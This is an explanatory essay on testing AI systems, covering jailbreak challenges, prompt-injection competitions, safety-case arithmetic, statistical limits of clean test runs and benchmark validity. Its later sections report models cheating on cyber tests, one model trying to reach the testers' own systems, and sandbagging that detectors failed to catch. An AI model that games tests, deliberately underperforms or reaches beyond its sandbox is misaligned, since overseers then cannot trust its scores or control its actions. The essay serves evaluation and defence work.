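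One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count it against the filters. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but a customer who depends on the whole system would have to count it as a break.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to keep attackers out. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but its evidence came from automated tests. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, which refused too many ordinary requests to be a practical product.

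In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have been another test in which nobody fully succeeded.

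The two exercises differed in too many ways to show what caused their different results. Participants in the challenge could check their answers with an automatic grader as they went, which Anthropic says made their task easier than a real attacker's. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were correct, but wouldn't have to finish within a week.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the success criterion, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the criterion because making such a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They give the example of an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed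 answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

That reasoning is much less reassuring when a single good answer can cause the harm, as in some cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions an alleged jailbreak of this narrower kind, after which the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its 2026 launch.

### One competition, three success rates

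The billing agent can take actions, and it reads text written by strangers. In spring 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, held a month-long competition to attack agents like it. Contestants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which of 22 models they were attacking. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and experts at the institute could review appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

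That is a success rate of about 3.4 per cent. The average rate per user session, which could include several attempts, was 12.7 per cent. Contestants also repeatedly got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour they tried to produce, so by that measure the rate was 100 per cent. A company could truthfully quote any of these figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. The 3.4 per cent figure is close to useless for the billing firm, because an attacker who fails thirty times can usually try again.

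The breakdown by route is more useful. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, against 27.1 per cent for attacks hidden in other material that the agent read. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 4.2 per cent for direct attacks and 36.8 per cent for hidden ones. If the firm's two specialists typed commands to the agent but never submitted a hostile bug report, they did not test the route that worked best in the competition.

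The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Most models broke the rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 tries, and larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. These models are all old now, so the rates don't describe current ones. A reader still needs to know what a newer success rate is a percentage of.

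### What happens when the attackers know the defence

Researchers who propose a new safeguard often test it against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems, but real attackers can change their methods to suit the safeguard they face. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, using methods adapted to each one and plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences. Against one defence, 2 per cent of the attacks in a standard set had succeeded, while the adapted attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

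They also measured how much inside knowledge can help an attacker. An automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no information about the design of one defence, and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it. A team's failure to break safeguards it knew nothing about is therefore weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who has read the documentation.

In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, over 500 participants together broke every defence in a selected subset of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. This compares many people with a single program, and automated attacks have improved since. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

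The twelve defences may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, and deliberately set aside how much effort it took. They grant that even a breakable filter stops some unsophisticated attackers. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many attackers the filter stops, which depends heavily on how much effort an attack takes.

### Turning hours into an estimate of harm

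*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use a red team's estimate of the effort needed to evade safeguards. The imaginary developer in the paper has a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model lacks this ability. The safety case's top-level claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold *T*.

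Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, along one known path. The second is that the safeguards, together with the developer's promises to act on bad news, keep the risk on that path below *T*. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people use the assistant.

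The evidence for the middle claim comes mainly from a red team. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path, and the red teamers try to get them answered. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Banning the red teamers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds the hours a real user would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures how long that delay would be.

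Red teaming is weak evidence if the red teamers don't try hard. Clymer and colleagues want contractors who have a record of breaking safeguards, earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the developer. The developer drops those who do much worse than the others. Red teamers are also allowed to start with the easiest requests, which real attackers usually can't do because they need particular answers in a particular order.

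The next step is to estimate how many people the extra work would defeat. In a simplified form, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × Σ *f*(*t*) × *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, *f*(*t*) is the share of attackers who keep going for a time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success. Safeguards lower *p*. An attacker who spends 90 days, 60 of them getting past safeguards and 30 on useful work, has the same chance of success as someone who spends 30 days with an unguarded assistant. The added risk is *R* with the guarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

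Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year make an attempt and that the red team needed two days of evasion for every day of useful work.

| How long the attacker persists | Attempts a year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 25 | 0.4% | 8% | 1% |
| 180 days | 5 | 2% | 20% | 4% |
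| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.2** | **3.7** | **0.45** |

Without safeguards, the assistant would add 3.5 successful attacks a year, and the safeguards cut this to 0.25. If the developer had set its limit at 0.3, it could release the model.

The weakest assumption here is that every attacker has to do all the work of evasion themselves. If one in ten gets a working universal jailbreak from an internet forum, the added risk becomes 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.58 successes a year. That is nearly twice the limit, although the red team's original hours haven't changed.

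Clymer and colleagues anticipate this. Their red team keeps working after release and may look for jailbreaks online or buy them, so the effort it measures should fall when a jailbreak starts to circulate. The developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. But the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. Clymer and colleagues have no solution for harms that take days instead of months.

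The other inputs are uncertain too. Experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist, and a few more determined attackers would change the answer considerably. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is more helpful than no model. I think it is mostly useful for showing which guess the release decision depends on.

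### How long does it take to break a model now?

The best-known measurements of effort come from the AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that, in the same comparison, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

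The gain was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the head of the institute's red team said companies had concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and that others still took about ten minutes. Times also varied between providers, from around 30 minutes to five hours.

The figures from 2026 are no higher. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of the system card by the security company Penligent, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch,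 some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those particular attacks.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the same model that month and found no universal attack. They tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of known techniques on four leading models, and called a combination universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas of danger. No combination was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert-chosen ones were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the expert-chosen ones were.

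Timm and colleagues also report the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models where they found none, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower bound of about $14,000.

Both results for GPT-5.6 can be right. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and their $14,000 figure applies to someone who searches as they did. The institute had extensive inside access and tested versions that OpenAI later patched. A buyer could conclude that the model is very secure from the leaderboard alone, or that it is easy to break from the institute's findings alone. The leaderboard is good evidence that the model resists cheap, familiar attacks, which Timm and colleagues call a minimum standard, but poor evidence of how it would fare against a skilled team with time to adapt.

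An hours figure is also limited because it usually records one team's first success, and another team might have been faster through luck or better software. It doesn't measure how long the next attacker will need, since copying a published jailbreak takes minutes however long it took to find.

### Is it security theatre?

The sharpest criticism of red teaming is that it is security theatre, a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues gave the criticism that name. Besides studying the six exercises, they surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what should follow from it. All six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

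A company that finds a fault and repairs it has good reason to go ahead, but the companies often disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues write that, in every exercise, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to offering it to regulators as an answer to every worry about safety. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that companies can adjust the threats they test for and invoke red teaming whenever the public becomes concerned.

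Practitioners accept part of this criticism. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team agrees that some scepticism is healthy, but defends red teaming with cases in which it attacked whole products as a real adversary would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming a small part of the necessary toolset and says most exercises focus too narrowly on the model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) agrees that red teaming is not a complete solution and argues for public exercises run by third parties.

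Some red teaming changes the systems it examines. The AI Security Institute reports that its work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. This answers the charge that the attacks are only for show, but not the charge that companies use them to justify decisions they have already made. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in The Indian Express in May 2026, reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. If every model has gaps and companies release most of them anyway, finding a gap can't be what decides whether a model is released.

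A limit that the company sets before the attack begins, like the *T* in the misuse case, would decide it. Before its two specialists start work, the billing firm could write down that if the agent issues even one forbidden command, it will lose write access until the specialists have tried and failed to repeat the attack on a repaired version.

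## How many clean tests are enough?

The billing firm will tolerate one faulty change in a thousand, and its agent has passed 500 tests out of 500. Suppose that the agent fails at some fixed but unknown rate *p*, and that every test is an independent draw from the work it will do in practice. The agent then passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians customarily reject any rate at which the clean run had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The highest rate they can't reject is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

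*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 500 passes therefore do not rule out a failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent, six times the firm's limit. The firm would need about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
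|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one in a million. It has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so testing on this scale can hardly distinguish it from a perfect agent. But if people use it a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is good enough. A developer that tests twenty different agents, each of which fails once in a thousand changes, should expect one of them to pass all 3,000 tests.

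### Thirty versions of the same test

Test prompts are rarely independent. A tester might write 100 templates and fill in each one 30 ways, with different names and amounts, to get 3,000 prompts. An agent that handles one version of a template will probably handle the others too, so the later versions add less information than the first.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the results within a template are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 30 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5, or 15.5. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. This result is approximate, because the correction was designed for averages. If we assume that each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta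 distribution, the bound is about 0.75 per cent, still far above the firm's limit.

The same problem affects the error bars on ordinary test scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives standard errors that allow for clusters of related results. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, these can be more than three times as large as those that ignore the clusters. Many published scores have no error bars.

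A tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because the results don't vary within or between templates. The bound could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if the correlation is 0, to 3 per cent, if it is 1. The tester has to use an estimate from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or assume a correlation of 1 and count each template as a single test. Writing more templates helps, since with 1,000 templates and three prompts from each, a correlation of 0.5 would only raise the bound from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

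The most familiar formula for an error bar also doesn't work here, because it gives a width of zero when no test has failed. *Position* (2025) argues against using these error bars on fewer than a few hundred test items, and gives a 20-question benchmark as one example. A system that got all 20 questions right could still have a failure rate of 14 per cent.

### Why testing could not certify an aircraft

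Aviation engineers had to deal with much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

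Requiring a failure rate of one in a billion per hour is not unreasonable for a large fleet, though it sounds absurd. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which the failure rate of a program had dropped from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and failures from the remaining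 ones can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the billing agent fails its 2,000th test and the developer retrains it, the firm can't resume its count of clean tests at 1,999. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

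Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are difficult for every team.

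A firm that uses one AI model to check another also needs many tests to show that failures are rare. Suppose each model fails on 1 per cent of tasks. If they fail independently, both fail on one task in 10,000. If all their failures fall among the hardest tenth of tasks, where each fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail on one task in 1,000, even if their failures are independent within that tenth. To show that the joint failure rate is as low as one in 10,000, the firm would have to test the models together, using as many tests as it would need to show that rate for a single model.

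Littlewood and Strigini also found that, after software has run without failure for some time, someone with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running for as long again without failure. The chance that it will last nine times as long again is only one in ten. A good track record also provides limited assurance. If a company's development method has succeeded five times out of five, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of a sixth success at six in seven.

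Computers have become much faster since 1993, and testers can now run millions of prompts against a model. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their 1993 paper and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They write that easier simulation raises the limit, but also makes doubts about the test equipment and the pass-or-fail judgements matter more. If an automatic grader recognises only half of an agent's failures, the upper bound on its failure rate after a clean run doubles. If the grader never recognises a particular kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

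### Starting from a cautious belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can supply. An assessor may be able to say only that she is 80 per cent confident the rate is below some figure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a partial belief like hers and fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

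For example, suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the billing agent fails in at most one change in 10,000, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most one in 1,000. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with her belief puts the 80 per cent at exactly one in 10,000. It puts the other 20 per cent just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of passing the tests. After *n* clean tests, the odds that the agent is acceptable are

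(0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

These odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, after about 1,730 tests. She needs more than 1,200 fewer tests than the classical bound requires, and she can state the probability that the agent is good enough, which the classical bound doesn't provide.

The number of tests she needs depends heavily on her starting confidence of 80 per cent. If she had started at 90 per cent, she would need only about 830 tests, and at 50 per cent about 3,270, which is more than the classical method requires. The method is also little help to anyone who needs to show a very low failure rate. If both rates in the example were a thousand times lower, she would need about 1.7 million clean tests and some reason to be 80 per cent confident beforehand that the agent fails at most once in ten million changes.

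Earlier versions of the method were for systems such as nuclear protection software, where any failure is serious, and they assumed that testing produced no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars, which do sometimes fail on the road.

### What can 271 million driverless miles show?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula as for the billing agent, the cars would need 275 million miles to show this at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. At 50 per cent confidence, which carmakers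 sometimes accept for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

Those figures assume a perfect record. The fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a death rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers'. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to 275 million, but the record includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was fatally struck by another car. Even if that were the only death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles.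 The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. The comparison is rough because the human rate covers all American roads, while Waymo has driven in only a handful of cities.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Kalra and Paddock had expected that comparing injuries and crashes would take an impractical number of miles unless the cars were at least 25 per cent better than human drivers. Waymo's advantage is far larger, so it needed far fewer miles to show it.

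An outside study also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Self-driving companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police, so the researchers had to judge which crashes to compare. They considered only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes serious enough for a person to have reported them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Results ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute couldn't make this comparison for other companies, because they don't have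 to publish their mileage.

All of this evidence comes from cars that were already carrying passengers, so it couldn't have justified the decision to start carrying them. Waymo calls it retrospective validation and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Kalra and Paddock had recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

### Forecasting a failure that has not happened yet

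A clean test is more informative if the tester records how close each prompt came to producing a failure. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Otherwise, they sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour.

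Jones and colleagues then look at the most dangerous prompts. A larger collection will usually contain a worse prompt, and they found that the highest elicitation probability rises fairly regularly as the collection grows. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in use.

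Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 per cent each have at least a one in a million chance of eliciting a bad answer, and the top 0.1 per cent have at least a one in 10,000 chance. The test will probably produce no bad answers. But moving from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent, a tenfold step in rarity, cuts the number of zeros in the odds by a third, from six (1,000,000) to four (10,000). If every further tenfold step does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts will elicit a bad answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

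Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main comparison across different sizes of test, the method predicted the worst prompt's probability to within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The average error there was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third were too low, understating the risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72 per cent of the time.

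Most of these results concern the probability of one exact answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that also counted other wordings of the answer, the forecasts were right three times out of four about when the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

Such a forecast can fail in several ways. It relies on ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues checked it against collections at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. The method can only extend a trend that is already visible. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and no test prompt contains it, the ten highest scores won't reveal the problem.

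### Stopping when everything has been covered

A tester could ignore failure rates and stop once the tests reach full coverage. For conventional software, coverage usually means the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. A language model performs much the same calculations whatever the prompt, so its testers usually try to cover the different kinds of input instead.

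The billing firm might list ten kinds of bug, ten parts of its product and ten sets of permissions, which makes 1,000 combinations. With 3,000 tests, it could try each combination three times and report full coverage. But after three clean tests, a combination's failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. A pass also guarantees little about similar inputs, unlike a successful brake test.

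Spreading the tests evenly also makes them less like real use. If nine-tenths of the firm's bugs fall into 50 of the combinations, those 50 have received only 150 tests, enough to bound the failure rate there at about 2 per cent. The firm could give common combinations more tests, but rare and dangerous ones would then get fewer.

A more informative stopping rule uses the failures found so far to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers sort the failures into kinds, count the kinds that have appeared exactly once, and divide that count by the number of tests. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If 3,000 tests produced 12 such kinds, the estimated chance is about 0.4 per cent. The result depends on how finely the testers sort the failures, and it ignores severity, so a misspelt comment counts as much as a deleted database. If the tests found no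 failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic.

Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. If the firm had checked its agent's 500 tests against a list of input types, it would have seen at once that none included a hostile bug report. But coverage can't show that the list is complete.

### The tests have to resemble real use

Every bound in this section applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) make a similar point about Waymo's cars, which travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites, a problem that millions of clean miles on city streets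 could not have ruled out.

A small difference between the test cases and later work can invalidate a bound. Suppose that 2 per cent of next year's bug reports are of a kind that never appeared last year, and that the agent gets one in ten of those wrong. Its failure rate will be at least 0.2 per cent, twice the firm's limit, however many of last year's bugs it has repaired without a mistake. The firm can reduce this risk by testing on recent work or by running a small trial, though neither protects against later changes. Testing on realistic work also doesn't help if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

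Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose that one bug report in a million would make the agent leak customer records. Ordinary customers will probably never write it, and the agent could pass millions of tests based on their reports. An attacker who finds that report can send it repeatedly, and it may work every time, however rare it is among ordinary reports. The firm's protection is the time and money he would need to find it. Counting clean tests doesn't measure this, but a red team can try to.

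## Do the tests show how the system really behaves?

Suppose the billing firm tests its agent on 3,000 recent bug reports, none of them near-copies of one another, and the agent passes every time. The firm can then put the failure rate below one in a thousand, if passing a test means the same thing as making a correct change at work. But the checks may measure some other skill, or the agent may behave well because it recognises a test. In a test of whether the agent could break into another company's network, a low score is the reassuring result. That score could be misleading too, because the testers may have brought out too little of the agent's ability or the agent may have held back on purpose.

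### What is the score a score of?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly and compare with the score. Nobody can observe skill at repairing software directly either. To pass one of the 500 problems, the billing agent had to understand the bug report, find the fault, write a repair and submit it in a form the checking program would accept. As with SWE-bench Verified, a skilled agent could fail because its answer was in the wrong form, and an unskilled one could pass by recalling a memorized repair.

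In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost every paper had a weakness. Although 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12 per cent took all their questions from easily available data. Only about half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

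Convenient questions can make test results misleading in ways that are hard to see from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success there wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

A benchmark can also be valid for a narrow claim but doubtful for a broader one. GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, is in their view a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. People have also used it as evidence of logical reasoning, but that needs further argument because the problems also test reading comprehension and calculation. Models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests that some of the original questions were in their training data.

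In the review, two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so small differences between the review's percentages mean little. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and those tests feature heavily in decisions about releasing the most capable models.

Most of the remedies take little work. The billing firm could give its agent some finished repairs and ask it only to submit them in the required form, which would show how many failures have nothing to do with repairing code. It could keep some bug reports private so that no future model trains on them. It should also read the failed attempts and check whether changes that passed the tests led to fewer complaints about invoices than changes that didn't. If they led to just as many, the score has no predictive value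 for this firm, even if it works well elsewhere.

The firm should read some of the passes too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automatic monitor it used to count the cases may miss some. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. A pass obtained that way would not be evidence of the skill the testers set out to measure, though it would be evidence of resourcefulness and perhaps of a serious problem.

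### A failed attempt is weak evidence of inability

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Elicitation is the testers' effort to rule out those explanations. Because elicitation is never complete, a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. An inability argument needs an upper bound, because it has to cover the best result anyone could get from the system, including people more patient or more skilful than the testers.

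Suppose, with invented numbers, that the billing agent fixes 40 out of 100 bugs when it can only read and edit files. If the testers let it run the program and see what breaks, it fixes 60. If they tell it to write its own checks first and allow it five attempts, it fixes 75. All three results come from the same model. Further training on good repairs might raise the result to 80. That would change the model, but anyone who could download the model could train it the same way.

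Test results for agents depend heavily on how much time and computing power the agents get. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research, and gave models the goal of taking control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of Astra's successes as failures, and someone might have used those failures to support an inability argument.

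The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, though The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a solution in just over five hours. In a separate study of computing budgets, AISI had already found that raising the usual caps changes models' measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them. But the test also favoured the models in some ways: the network had no human defenders, some of its Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are therefore a floor for what these models can do in a similar network, but the models may not succeed as often against real companies, most of which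 have quite different networks.

A test score is a lower bound on what a system can do, and no amount of testing makes it an upper bound. But testers can keep increasing the budget and improving the tools until the score stops rising, then leave a margin for what they missed, as the cyber template does. If the last doubling of the budget still raised the score, they haven't finished. A score that has levelled off is better evidence, although somebody may later find a technique that raises it again.

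### Could the system be holding back?

This remedy fails if a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Such a model can make its scores level off at any point below its real ability, so its results will look like those of a weaker model that isn't sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by December 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to. AISI had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. That is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging wouldn't leave much evidence.

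People developing a detector normally can't check its answers. An auditing game makes this possible by having one team create the problem and another try to find it. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the results of such a game, covering ten detection methods. A red team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions and left others honest. A blue team, which didn't know which were which, examined the models' answers, looked at their internal activity and tried training them further.

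The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbaggers, which were hiding some of their ability, from the honest models. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed against sandbaggers that had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Probes of the models' internal activity were more promising, but they could give wrong results because of other behaviour that the red team had trained into the models. Clever prompting didn't reliably recover the hidden ability either.

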